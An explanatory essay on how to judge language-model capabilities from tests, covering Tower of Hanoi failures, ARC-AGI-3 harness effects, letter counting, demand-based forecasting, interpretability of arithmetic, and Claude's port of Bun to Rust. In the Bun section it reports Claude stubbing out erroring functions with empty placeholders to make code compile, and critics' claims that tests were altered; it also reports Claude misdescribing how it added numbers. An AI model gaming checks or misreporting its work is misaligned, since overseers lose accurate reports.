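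### How long a full answer would be

To move *n* disks, a player moves the *n* − 1 smaller disks out of the way, moves the largest disk, and moves the smaller ones back on top. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one. One disk takes one move, so *n* disks take 2^*n* − 1. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply drafted largely by the model Claude Opus, estimates that writing down one move takes about 10 tokens.

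| Disks | Moves | Tokens needed to list them |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | about 10.5 million |

A model limited to 64,000 tokens can't list all the moves for a 13-disk Tower of Hanoi, however well it understands the puzzle. The moves for 12 disks won't fit either if the model lists them once while thinking and again in its answer.

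Lawsen argued that the collapse mostly reflected such limits. Models sometimes stopped on purpose, and one output included the explanation "to avoid making this too long". When he asked for a short program to print the moves, rather than a list of the moves, several models solved the 15-disk puzzle in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials to give a reliable success rate. He also pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people. Shojaee and colleagues had set such puzzles and counted every attempt as a failure.

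The River Crossing objection is decisive for those sizes. The output limit is a weaker explanation, because models were already failing with eight disks, where the list of moves takes about 2,550 tokens. In an earlier version of his reply, Lawsen put the limit at six or seven disks, close to the observed collapse, because he assumed that models wrote out the whole list again after every move. He corrected this when readers pointed out that models don't do that.

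In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible River Crossing puzzles and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They also reported that with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255. An output limit would cut a correct list short, but it wouldn't cause an error near the beginning. They rejected asking models for a program instead, because they wanted to know whether a model could carry out the steps itself, and programs for these puzzles are probably in its training data.

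### What the reruns found

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested whether the output limit explained the failures. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves of the Tower of Hanoi at a time, so that no single answer was long, and ran ten trials for each number of disks. The model still failed consistently with about eight or more disks.

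When tested only on River Crossing puzzles that can be solved, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved some with as many as 100 pairs when the boat held four people, and had the most trouble with five pairs and a boat for three. With a boat for four, one actor and agent can stay on board and ferry the other pairs across one at a time. This takes 197 crossings for 100 pairs, but each crossing is obvious. A boat for three can't hold two pairs, so that method doesn't work. A failure on a short puzzle therefore doesn't mean that the model will fail on a longer one.

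In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) looked for the cause of the Tower of Hanoi failures. They scrambled the disks' labels so a memorised solution wouldn't help, gave the models a simple rule for choosing each move, and asked for the first *c* moves. Accuracy still collapsed as *c* grew. Since the models didn't have to work out a method, Raju and Netrapalli blame small errors in *attention*, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token affects the next one. They suggest that these errors build up over a long text until the model produces a wrong token.

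Their formula for accuracy has two parameters. One is a noise rate, *r*, and the other is the number of directions in which an error can go. With two directions, the formula simplifies to

accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(*rc*²)).

The table compares this with the simpler assumption that every move has the same independent chance of error. Both columns use invented error rates that give 50% accuracy at 100 moves.

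| Moves | Errors build up | Same chance of error at each move |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | over 99.9% | 84% |
| 50 | 94% | 71% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 16% | 25% |
| 400 | 4% | 6% |

When errors build up, accuracy stays almost perfect at first as problems get larger, then falls steeply, even though the model works the same way throughout. A sudden collapse is therefore not evidence that the model has stopped reasoning on problems of that size. A formula based on this build-up fitted nearly all the results from eight kinds of task and about 200,000 prompts, but the fit doesn't prove the explanation, because nobody observed the errors building up inside the models. The formula also failed for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths, and the formula fitted once they made the model use a single method.

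If the problem is accumulated error, correcting mistakes along the way should fix it. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues did this with 20 disks in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). Their harness called GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without special training in reasoning, separately for each move. Each prompt contained the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model had to give the next move and the resulting position. The harness discarded overlong or badly formatted answers and repeated the question until one answer had come up three more times than any other. The system completed all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake.

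If a single answer is wrong one time in 1,000, there is practically no chance of getting a million moves right without voting. If an answer must lead by three votes to be chosen, and errors are independent, the chance of choosing a wrong move falls to about (0.001/0.999)³, or one in a billion. The chance of any mistake in the whole solution is then about 0.1%.

### Which part of the claim survives

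The reasoning models of early 2025 couldn't reliably write out Tower of Hanoi solutions of more than about 100 to 200 moves by themselves, even when they had the method. That part of the claim still holds, and it mattered to anyone who wanted such a model to carry out a long procedure in one go.

The broader conclusion about reasoning doesn't follow. In Meyerson and colleagues' experiment, even a small model could choose each move and work out the resulting position, although people supplied the strategy and the harness corrected errors by voting at every step. A failure in one long answer could mean that the model chose the wrong move or that it lost track of where the disks were. *LEAD* (2026) can distinguish these errors because it asks for the resulting position after every move.

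Some of the failures are still unexplained. The models in the Apple study had trouble with River Crossing puzzles of just three pairs, which take 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that examples of larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web. But Gemini 2.5 Pro had little difficulty with puzzles that, like the three-pair version, used a two-person boat, so the weakness may be specific to certain models. All these results are from 2025 models, so they don't show how many moves a 2026 model can write out without error.

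### One model, two scores on the same day

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of simple, unfamiliar video games. A model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two best scores for the same model on the same private set of games, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The 62.7% comes from the Standard harness, which allows a fair comparison between companies' models because it gives them all the same minimal interface. The score measures how well Astra plays when it can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write.

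Astra scored its 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models. The harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the history when it gets too long.

The two runs also used different settings for how much the model reasons, but that doesn't explain the gap, because the Provider Adapter score was between 36 and 81 points higher at every setting. With reasoning set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817, while its 62.7% run cost $26,098.

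OpenAI had found the cause two months earlier by reading logs. Its GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% on the benchmark, although it had completed much longer commercial games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. Changing both settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's tests of Astra later showed the same kind of gain.

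After Astra's release, many reports, including one from TNW, compared its 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that those scores came from different harnesses. With the Standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. The rest of the rise to 99.9% came mostly from the change of harness.

Which score is relevant depends on how Astra will be used. The higher score is more relevant to someone who will use it with OpenAI's memory features, while someone whose software discards the model's reasoning between steps should expect something closer to the lower one. Many jobs also require deciding what to write down, so the failures with the Standard harness aren't just a technical fault.

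### Chess in game notation

An older example shows how much the form of a prompt can matter. In September 2023, users discovered that OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct could play chess at the level of a good amateur when the prompt looked like a published record of a game, with the players' names followed by the moves so far, such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3". Anyone who had only discussed chess with OpenAI's chat models of the time would have concluded that such systems could barely play.

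In November 2024 the blogger Dynomight had several language models play chess against the program Stockfish on a weak setting. gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct won easily, and nearly all the others, including newer ones, did terribly. But GPT-4o improved a lot after Dynomight added a few examples to the prompt and had it write out all the previous moves before choosing the next one. So GPT-4o's first results had understated how well it could play, although this doesn't fully explain why the older model was so much better.

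Raju and Netrapalli found a similar effect in arithmetic. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash write numbers as polynomials before multiplying them, so that each digit was labeled with its place. Flash then did better than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro with an ordinary prompt.

### What a screenshot of "strawberry" leaves out

In 2024 many people shared screenshots in which a chat model gave the number of r's in "strawberry" as two instead of three. Models receive text as tokens, so they don't have direct access to the individual letters. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists tokenization, prompt format and output limits among the things that can affect a model's performance.

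A simple check is to put spaces between the letters. If the model then counts correctly, its problem was with spelling, not counting. The original answer is still a failure for someone who needs a spelling checker, but it is poor evidence that the model can't count invoices.

A screenshot also leaves out the model's version and settings, any earlier messages in which the user told the model to answer "two", and the number of times the user tried. If a million people ask the question and the model answers correctly 99.9% of the time, about 1,000 of them will have a genuine screenshot of a wrong answer. If the model is right half the time, about 500,000 will. Someone who sees a few of these screenshots online can't tell which kind of model produced them.

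Asking the question 100 times in fresh chats would show how reliably the model answers it. If 97 answers were correct, the exact 95% interval for its success rate would be about 91% to 99%. But the result would cover only one word, and developers may have trained their models on that word since it became famous. To find out whether a model can count letters in general, a tester would have to try it on other words drawn at random from a dictionary.

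### Auxiliary factors

In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) use the term *auxiliary oversight* for the mistake of assuming that a model's failure always shows it lacks the ability being tested. The name refers to overlooking *auxiliary factors*, which affect performance but aren't part of that ability. Their human example is a student who knows the material but does badly in an exam because she is nervous.

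They distinguish at least three kinds of auxiliary factor in language models. A test may require an unrelated skill, the model may not have enough room to compute the answer, or another process inside the model may interfere with the right one. Asking a model whether a sentence is grammatical is an example of the first kind, because it requires the ability to give an explicit verdict as well as a grasp of the grammar. A tester can avoid this extra requirement by checking whether the model gives a higher probability to a correct sentence than to a nearly identical incorrect one.

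Asking why a failure happened applies the distinction between competence and performance. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) adds that models and people should be judged by the same standard. If researchers excuse a person's slips of the tongue as irrelevant to that person's knowledge of grammar, they need a reason to count similar slips against a model.

One objection is that someone can always blame a failure on the prompt, the budget or the harness, and propose trying again with a different one. If no result could ever count against the claim that a model can do something, we can't use the claim to predict how the model will perform in practice.

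An excuse is reasonable if it leads to a testable prediction. OpenAI blamed the ARC-AGI-3 harness for deleting the model's reasoning. This implied that the score would rise if the harness kept the reasoning, and it did. Another excuse was that the output limit caused the failures with eight disks. Shorter answers should then have helped, but Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that they didn't.

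### When to stop making excuses

A fair stopping rule is to name, before the test, the conditions under which a failure would count against the claim. The people who believe the claim should help choose these conditions, so that they can't object to them afterwards.

Suppose someone claims that a model can solve the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi in a single answer at least 90% of the time. Before running it, both sides could agree on the following:

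1. **Conditions:** this version of the model, a prompt that its supporters have written, no tools and a limit of 64,000 tokens.
2. **Checks:** an ordinary program has solved the puzzle, and the grader has accepted that solution.
3. **Result:** the model makes 20 attempts, and 15 or fewer successes count against the claim. A system with a true success rate of 90% would do that badly only about 4% of the time.
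4. **Reruns:** the supporters may ask for one new set of 20 attempts, and only if the log shows a specific fault, such as a service failure. They must say what they expect to change.

The limit on reruns matters because, without one, a weak system will eventually pass by luck. A system with a true success rate of 70% has a 24% chance of getting at least 16 successes in 20 attempts. If its supporters can run the test five times, the chance that it passes at least once is 74%.

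How many conditions to try depends on the stakes. A company choosing software can reasonably stop after testing the setup it plans to use. Someone who wants to rule out a dangerous ability has to try many more prompts, tools and budgets, because other people will keep trying them after the test ends.

If the model fails under the agreed conditions, its supporters can propose a better harness, but they are then making a new claim about a different system. For example, Meyerson and colleagues' solution with 20 disks wouldn't support the claim that a model can solve eight disks in a single answer.

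## Look for a reason why the success should carry over

A few successes by a language model can support a broad claim if we know what produced them and can tell that the same cause will be present in the other tasks. For example, a chemist who measures the melting point of one pure sample of a compound can expect other pure samples to melt at the same temperature, because she knows that the melting point depends on the molecules, which are the same in every sample. A teacher who sees one pupil finish an exam early has no such reason to expect the rest of the class to do the same.

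A reason to expect the success to carry over could come from a statistical model of the system's abilities, if that model predicts results on new tasks. It could also come from knowing which process inside the system produced the answer.

### Rating tasks by what they demand

The most developed attempt to predict success from abilities is the "general scales" method in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025). It rates every test question on 18 scales, from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. Eleven scales cover mental abilities such as logical reasoning and working out what other people think, and five cover fields of knowledge. The remaining two, atypicality and volume, measure what makes a question harder without requiring more ability. An atypical question is unlikely to have appeared in books or on the web. Volume rises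 with the logarithm of the time a competent person needs, so only one of the 18 scales measures human working time. Putting ten easy sums into one question raises its volume but not its demand for quantitative reasoning. A separate number records how hard the answer is to guess.

The levels describe how hard a question is for people. As a rule of thumb, about one person in ten can answer a level 2 question, one in 100 a level 3 question and one in 10,000 a level 5 question.

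GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, following written instructions with three examples for each level. Five of the researchers also rated a sample of 900, and GPT-4o's ratings matched their consensus well (0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good agreement).

The researchers then ran 15 language models on all the questions. To find a model's ability on one scale, they took the questions that demanded no more on any other scale and fitted a curve of success rate against demand level. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%, just as METR's time horizon is the task length at which its curve crosses 50%. For example, the largest Llama 3.1 model had an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of the natural sciences, and it correctly answered 62% of the questions used for that estimate. If someone added many copies of the level 5 questions to the test, the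 model's average would drop below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3 because its success rate at each level wouldn't change.

*Nature* published the study on 1 April 2026. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) reports that the study helps explain why researchers disagree about whether language models can reason: their tests demand very different levels of the same abilities. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, another summary of the study, adds that the same model can score above 90% on a "reasoning" test with low demands and below 15% on one with high demands. So a success at reasoning should carry over only to tasks that demand about the same level of reasoning or less, and that don't demand a high level of any other ability.

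### How well the ratings predict success on unseen tasks

For each language model, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate program to estimate the chance that the model would answer a given question correctly. The program, a *random forest*, combines the votes of many simple decision trees. It received only the question's 19 numbers. The researchers compared it with two programs that worked from the question's text. One used numbers representing the average meaning of the words, and the other was a small language model they had trained to make the same predictions.

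They scored the programs by *AUROC*, the probability that a program gives a higher estimate to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The averages below give more weight to the more accurate of the 15 models.

| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Average word meaning | Trained language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
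| From tasks left out of training | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| From whole benchmarks left out of training | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

The demand ratings were no better than the trained language model on familiar tasks, but they were better on new ones, as we should expect if they measure something that affects success on many kinds of task. The word-based program had apparently learnt patterns that held only in its training tasks. When it predicted GPT-4o's results, its score fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.40 on new benchmarks, where it tended to give GPT-4o's failures a higher chance of success than its actual successes.

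Even the demand ratings put a success and a failure from the left-out benchmarks in the wrong order about a quarter of the time. They did worst on models trained to reason before answering, where a forecast would be most useful now. For o1, the strongest model in the study, the score was 0.85 on familiar tasks and 0.71 on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues think this is partly because the set has too few questions hard enough for o1 to fail. The models of 2026 are stronger still, so the problem should be worse for them unless the set gains harder questions.

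The researchers also left out tasks that need long answers or have several valid answers, since software can't grade those reliably. The results therefore support forecasts about short, checkable questions but provide little evidence about reports, negotiations or month-long projects.

Microsoft gives a higher figure, about 88% "accuracy" on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o and the largest Llama 3.1. In the 2025 version of the study, the nearest figures are AUROC scores of 0.88 and 0.87 for those two models on familiar tasks. On new tasks, the scores were 0.85 and 0.84. An AUROC of 0.88 doesn't mean that 88% of forecasts are right. Accuracy would also be a poor measure here, because o1 answered 84% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success for o1 would be 84% accurate.

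The forecasts rely on thousands of graded answers from the same language model, so the method doesn't make a single success more informative by itself. A reduced set of 6,179 questions did give nearly the same ability profiles as the full set. Once the model's answers have been graded, forecasting its performance on a new task requires only that task's ratings.

### Two one-hour tasks with different demands

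Here is an example with invented figures. A company has two tasks that each take a skilled person an hour. One is to find the error in a loan calculation. The other is to work out, from a long chain of emails, which colleagues still believed that a project was on schedule. Suppose that a model's chance of meeting a demand *d* with an ability *a* is

1 / (1 + e^(2(*d* − *a*))),

that it always meets a demand of 0, and that it has to meet every demand to succeed.

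| Scale | Model's ability | Loan task: demand | Chance | Email task: demand | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative reasoning | 5 | 4 | 88% | 0 | 100% |
| Working out what others think | 2.5 | 0 | 100% | 4 | 5% |
| Finding relevant information | 4.5 | 3 | 95% | 3 | 95% |
| **All demands** | | | **84%** | | **5%** |

On these figures, the model will probably find the loan error and will almost certainly fail with the emails, although a forecast based on human time alone would give it the same chance on both tasks. Its success on the loan task shouldn't change the forecast for the emails much, because the loan task didn't require the ability that the email task needs most.

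The 5% depends on the rule that the model must meet every demand. Suppose the emails also include a record of who opened the message about the delay. The model could then get the answer by finding that record, without working out what anyone thought. If either ability is enough, the chance of success is 1 − (0.95 × 0.05), or about 95%, even though the model's abilities and the ratings are the same as before.

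### The same answers, different abilities

Rules like these are part of what Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, call a theory of capability. They argue that a test score is always an inference about ability and depends on such a theory, even if the tester doesn't state one. Someone who reports average accuracy, for example, assumes that every question is equally informative. Developers of school and university tests use *item response theory*, which gives more credit for success on harder questions. Other theories list the skills for each question and specify whether a test-taker needs all of them or any one.

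Jo and Wilson applied four theories to the answers of seven small open models on eight short tasks. One model was as accurate at recognising sarcasm as at picking out a word that belongs to a category, but its ability, as estimated by item response theory, was lower on sarcasm because the sarcasm questions were easier.

The theories also gave different estimates of the models' social reasoning. Under one list of skills, only weak social reasoning could explain why the models did badly at recommending films. When a second list added world knowledge as a separate skill, the models' estimated social reasoning rose markedly, because ignorance of films could explain many of the same errors. The two lists lead to different forecasts for a new task that needs social reasoning but no general knowledge, so results on such a task would help to choose between them.

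Jo and Wilson argue that a clear theory shows what a test score is supposed to predict. This is their reply to the objection that a test only needs to predict how well a system does in real use, whatever its score means, though they accept that tests may ultimately have to be judged by real use. They also advise testers to repeat the analysis under other plausible theories. If the forecast for a new task changes as much as it did with the emails, the results so far aren't enough to tell how the model will do on that task.

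### Abilities or just size

A statistical model can also indicate an ability that isn't there. As with Kosinski's two kinds of false-belief task, scores on different tests may rise together only because some language models are much larger than others.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) analyzes the scores of 4,395 models on 19 multiple-choice tasks. Factor analysis, a standard method from psychology, produced one dominant factor that explained 72% of the variation the tasks shared. Models with more parameters tended to score higher on that factor, and Kearns argues that it is mostly a proxy for model size.

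In Kearns's alternative, the *structured capabilities model*, a language model's size influences several abilities, and each score is an imperfect measure of them. Kearns found three main abilities. The first mattered most for tasks such as counting objects and reading simple tables, the second for tasks that need a feel for meaning, such as recognising sarcasm, and the third for keeping track of changes over many steps.

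To test whether these abilities carry over, Kearns left out each of the 19 tasks in turn and estimated every model's abilities from the other 18. The average squared error in predicting scores on the missing task was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for a rival method that also combines scores from several tasks and 3.56 for a forecast from model size alone. On all 19 tasks, both methods that used a model's scores on other tasks predicted better than the forecast from size.

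The evidence that the new model beats its rival is much weaker. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single task. The missing task wasn't entirely new either, because Kearns used the lowest-scoring 80% of models on it to learn which abilities it drew on, and then predicted the scores of the rest. Unlike demand ratings, this method can't forecast scores on a task that no model has tried.

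Kearns also warns that the model can't show that its abilities cause the scores, because it only describes patterns in them. To test for causes, researchers have to change something inside a language model and see what happens to its answers. They have gone furthest with this in arithmetic.

### A small network with a general method

*Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2023) examines the inner workings of a small neural network that had learnt *modular addition*, which works like adding hours on a clock. This clock had 113 positions, numbered 0 to 112, so 100 + 20 came to 7. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It first memorised the answers for those pairs and did badly on the rest. Much later in training, it began to get the others right too.

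The researchers found that the finished network treated each number as an angle on a circle. For a number *a*, it represented the sine and cosine of *wa*, where *w* is 2π*k*/113 and *k* is a whole number. It then combined the values for *a* and *b* according to a rule from school trigonometry:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*).

A similar rule gives the sine. From these two values the network scored every possible answer *c* by cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)). The score is 1 when *c* is the right answer, because the angle is then a whole number of turns, and less than 1 for every other *c*. With a single value of *k*, the best wrong answer would score 0.998. The network added up the scores from several values of *k*, which widened the gap. Removing the parts that carried these angles made its answers worse, which is evidence that the network relied on them.

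This method doesn't depend on whether a pair was in the training data, so someone who understood it could predict success on all 12,769 pairs after seeing a few correct answers. They couldn't extend that prediction beyond those pairs, because the network can't take in the number 114 or do ordinary addition with large numbers. The example is unusually easy to check, since a computer can test every pair in moments. Most tasks people give to language models have far too many possible inputs for that, and nobody has a comparable account of how models do them.

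### How language models add

Researchers have found messier methods in large language models. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin and colleagues (2024) studied how several open models, including Llama 3, answered short arithmetic questions. They found a "bag of heuristics", a collection of simple partial rules followed by individual neurons, rather than a single procedure. Some neurons responded when the answer lay within a certain range, for example, and others when one of the numbers had a certain last digit. Each rule favoured some answers over others, and the right answer usually came out ahead because several rules favoured it at once.

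Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the size of the sum, and another computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95. The last-digit pathway was also active in very different text, such as when the model calculated a journal's year of publication from its volume number. This is direct evidence that part of the method carries over from sums to another kind of task.

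Each of these methods could produce the same correct answer to 36 + 59, but they would support different forecasts.

| How the system adds | Other sums it should get right | Errors to expect |
|---|---|---|
| It recalls a stored answer | Only others that it has stored | Failure on unfamiliar sums |
| It follows one general procedure | All those the procedure covers | Few, with no weak spots |
| It combines many partial rules | Those where enough rules apply | More where few rules apply |
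| It joins a rough estimate to a last digit | Those where the estimate is less than 5 out | Wrong by 10, with the right last digit |

We can tell the last row apart from the method taught at school by the errors each produces. A pupil who forgets to carry the one answers 85, which is also wrong by 10. But that mistake always makes the answer too small, and it can't happen with 32 + 51, where there is nothing to carry. A bad estimate could make either sum too large or too small. A few hundred sums would show which pattern a model's errors follow, even if nobody can look inside the model.

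A model can misreport how it solved a problem, so asking it is not a substitute for examining its internal computation. When Anthropic researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of carrying the one, but they had seen it use a different method.

These accounts cover small pieces of behaviour in models that are now old. Anthropic reported that its method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts it tried. A model may also change its method as a task grows. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that Gemini 2.5 Pro did this in ordinary addition. An explanation of how a model adds two-digit numbers may therefore not apply to 20-digit numbers.

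If a harness lets a model write and run a program, a person can read the program in the log and see the method the model used. A correct program for adding a column of figures will also work on other columns, so one success with it supports a broad prediction about that task, but it doesn't show that the model will write a correct program for a different task.

### Predictions that a rival explanation would get wrong

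An explanation invented after the results are known can fit almost anything. Stronger evidence comes from writing down a prediction in advance, for tasks where a rival explanation predicts the opposite.

A few successes on problems where a shortcut would usually fail can be better evidence of a general ability than many successes on problems where the shortcut would usually work. Suppose a model has solved some problems, either through a general ability or through a shortcut that happens to work on problems of that kind. On another set of similar problems, the general ability would succeed 80% of the time and the shortcut 75%. Each success then favours the general ability by only 80 to 75, and even 20 successes in a row favour it by less than 4 to 1. If the tester instead picks problems on which the general ability would still succeed 80% of the time but the shortcut only 10%, each success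 favours the general ability by 8 to 1, and three in a row favour it by 512 to 1.

McCoy and colleagues' cipher test compared two explanations that predicted different results. Counting steps predicted similar results at shifts of 2 and 3, while their own explanation correctly predicted that GPT-4 would do much worse at the rarer shift of 2. The invented languages that went against familiar word patterns also tested a rival explanation, but there the models' successes were the informative results.

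By this standard, the evidence for demand ratings is good but incomplete. Zhou and colleagues kept whole benchmarks out of the training data and compared their forecasts with those of rival programs. But the benchmarks were already public, and the researchers had the language models' answers to all of them. Forecasts published before anyone runs a new model on new tasks would be a harder test.

The 512 to 1 figure also holds only if no third explanation is possible. Contamination would be one, so testers have to rule it out on the new problems as carefully as they did on the original.

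A company could run a small version of this test before relying on a profile like the one in the loan and email example. It would pick ten short tasks that rely heavily on the model's weakest ability and ten much longer ones that are undemanding except in volume. The time people need for each task would predict more successes on the short tasks, while the profile would predict more on the long ones. The company would write down both forecasts, run all 20 tasks and compare the results with the forecasts. If the model did better on the short tasks, the profile would have given no good reason to expect the model's successes to carry over.

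## A worked judgement: from one large software project to others

After a language model rewrote Bun, a large program, some programmers concluded in 2026, in one form or another, that language models can carry out other software projects of that size. This claim is a good example for applying all the steps together.

Bun runs programs written in JavaScript, the main programming language of the web, and includes related tools such as a package installer. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version in Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory themselves. Bun's developers kept making mistakes with this, which caused crashes and memory leaks. Rust's compiler, which turns code written in that language into something a machine can run, rejects many such mistakes. In May 2026 Sumner used Anthropic's Claude to translate, or *port*, Bun from Zig to Rust. Anthropic has owned Bun since December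 2025, and Sumner works there.

### What Sumner reports

Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, gives these figures:

| | |
|---|---|
| Original program | 535,496 lines of Zig, in 1,448 files |
| Time | 11 days, ending on 14 May |
| Model | a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, with up to 64 copies running at once |
| Harness | about 50 workflows in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool |
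| Supervision | one engineer |
| Result | about 1 million added lines, which passed all of Bun's tests on six platforms |
| Cost | about $165,000 at Anthropic's prices for customers |
| His estimate without AI | three engineers for about a year |

Each workflow was a loop in which one copy of Claude translated a file, two others looked for faults, and another corrected them. The reviewing copies saw only the changed code, without the reasoning behind it, and were told to assume the code was wrong.

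None of the code worked when the translation was finished. Further workflows fixed about 16,000 compiler errors and then went through the failing tests. In two days, the number of test files with failures on Bun's test servers fell from 972 to 23.

### Three versions of the claim

Willison (2026) quotes two programmers who drew wider conclusions. On the day Sumner adopted the new code, Mitchell Hashimoto wrote that Bun could be in "probably any language they want in roughly a week or two". In August, Paul Dix wrote that AI can produce highly complex software and refine it until it works, for anyone who can build a verification system and give proper direction.

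Hashimoto's task class contains only ports of Bun. Dix's is much larger, but it includes only software that somebody can check. The claim about all projects of that size has neither limit. The full claim might be that a publicly available model, with one supervising engineer and $165,000, would complete, to a releasable standard, most software projects that would take three engineers a year.

### Help and attempts

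Sumner was unusually well qualified to supervise the work. He had written the first version of Bun by hand in a year, starting by porting another program's code from one language to another. Before the Rust port, he spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate common patterns, then tried the method on three files. He monitored the workflows for most of the 11 days.

Sumner also had to step in when things went wrong. Within two minutes of the start of the full run, copies of Claude were using commands that interfered with one another's work. Later, when the goal was to make the code compile, Claude replaced functions that had errors with empty placeholders. He changed the instructions each time, and the problems stopped. The success therefore came from a model, a harness and an expert working together.

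The number of attempts is harder to establish. Sumner describes a single project with several false starts. But he began it as an experiment he didn't expect to work, and Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* reports that on 5 May he suggested the code might never become part of Bun. If he had thrown the code away, we would probably have heard much less about the project. Other teams may have abandoned similar rewrites without telling anyone, and nobody knows how many.

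### Faults found after the tests passed

Passing the tests is good evidence that the port worked, but people disagree about how strong that evidence is. Sumner says he didn't skip or delete any tests. According to Techzine, critics say some tests were changed so that the Rust version would pass. These statements could both be true, since changing a test isn't deleting it. Running the Rust version against the tests as they were before the port would show how much the changes mattered.

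Andrew Kelley, who created Zig and so has a stake in the matter, makes a more general objection. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), he asks why tests that missed so many bugs in the Zig code should be enough to catch the bugs in a million lines of unreviewed Rust. "Unreviewed" is too strong, because copies of Claude reviewed every line and Sumner read a lot of the code himself. But no person read all of it, and Kelley is right that the tests had gaps.

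By July, Sumner knew of 19 *regressions*, faults the port had introduced, and he says his team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, an instruction sat inside a check called an assertion. Zig runs such an instruction in every version of the program. The Rust equivalent of the check leaves it out of the version users get, so the feature worked for developers but broke for some users.

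Other reports are harder to count for or against the port:

- Rust allows programmers to mark code as "unsafe", which lets them do things that the compiler can't verify. Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), which an AI system generated, counted 13,365 such places a week after the port. Sumner's figure in July was still about 13,000, though these blocks made up only about 4% of the code.
- *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) describes a bug report showing that even code not marked "unsafe" could cause memory errors.
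- *Bun’s Rust rewrite hardens runtime, HTTP, and installs* (2026) lists fixes for 36 security issues in the week that included the port's completion. Some or all of them may have been in the Zig version too.

The strongest evidence that the port works comes from its use. Claude Code has run on the Rust version since 17 June, and Sumner says barely anyone noticed. Willison found the names of 563 Rust source files in his own copy of Claude Code, which supports the claim that users are running the new version.

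*Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) announced the first stable release of the Rust version on 20 August, 14 weeks after the port was finished. *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* (Piirainen) lists the release dates that Sumner announced and missed, starting with 7 July. The release also contained many new features, so the port didn't cause all of the delay. Still, the 11 days cover only the time the port took to pass the tests, and someone planning a similar project should allow much longer before release.

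Bun 1.4 also passes 1,517 more of the Node.js tests than the previous version did. Node.js is the established program that Bun is meant to replace, and its own developers wrote those tests, so the increase partly answers Kelley's objection. But the increase reflects months of further work as well as the port, and some parts of Bun still fail most of their Node.js tests.

### A C compiler written from scratch

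Anthropic had reported another large software project in February. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler for the programming language C. Without internet access, they produced 100,000 lines of Rust in two weeks, over nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000.

The compiler can build a working version of Linux 6.9 for three kinds of processor. It also builds other large programs, such as the database PostgreSQL, and passes 99% of most compiler test suites. But Carlini lists several gaps:

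- It relies on GCC, an established C compiler, for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs.
- Its own assembler and linker, which turn compiled code into a finished program, are still unreliable.
- It fails to build some projects.
- The programs it produces run less efficiently than those from GCC with all of GCC's optimisations switched off.

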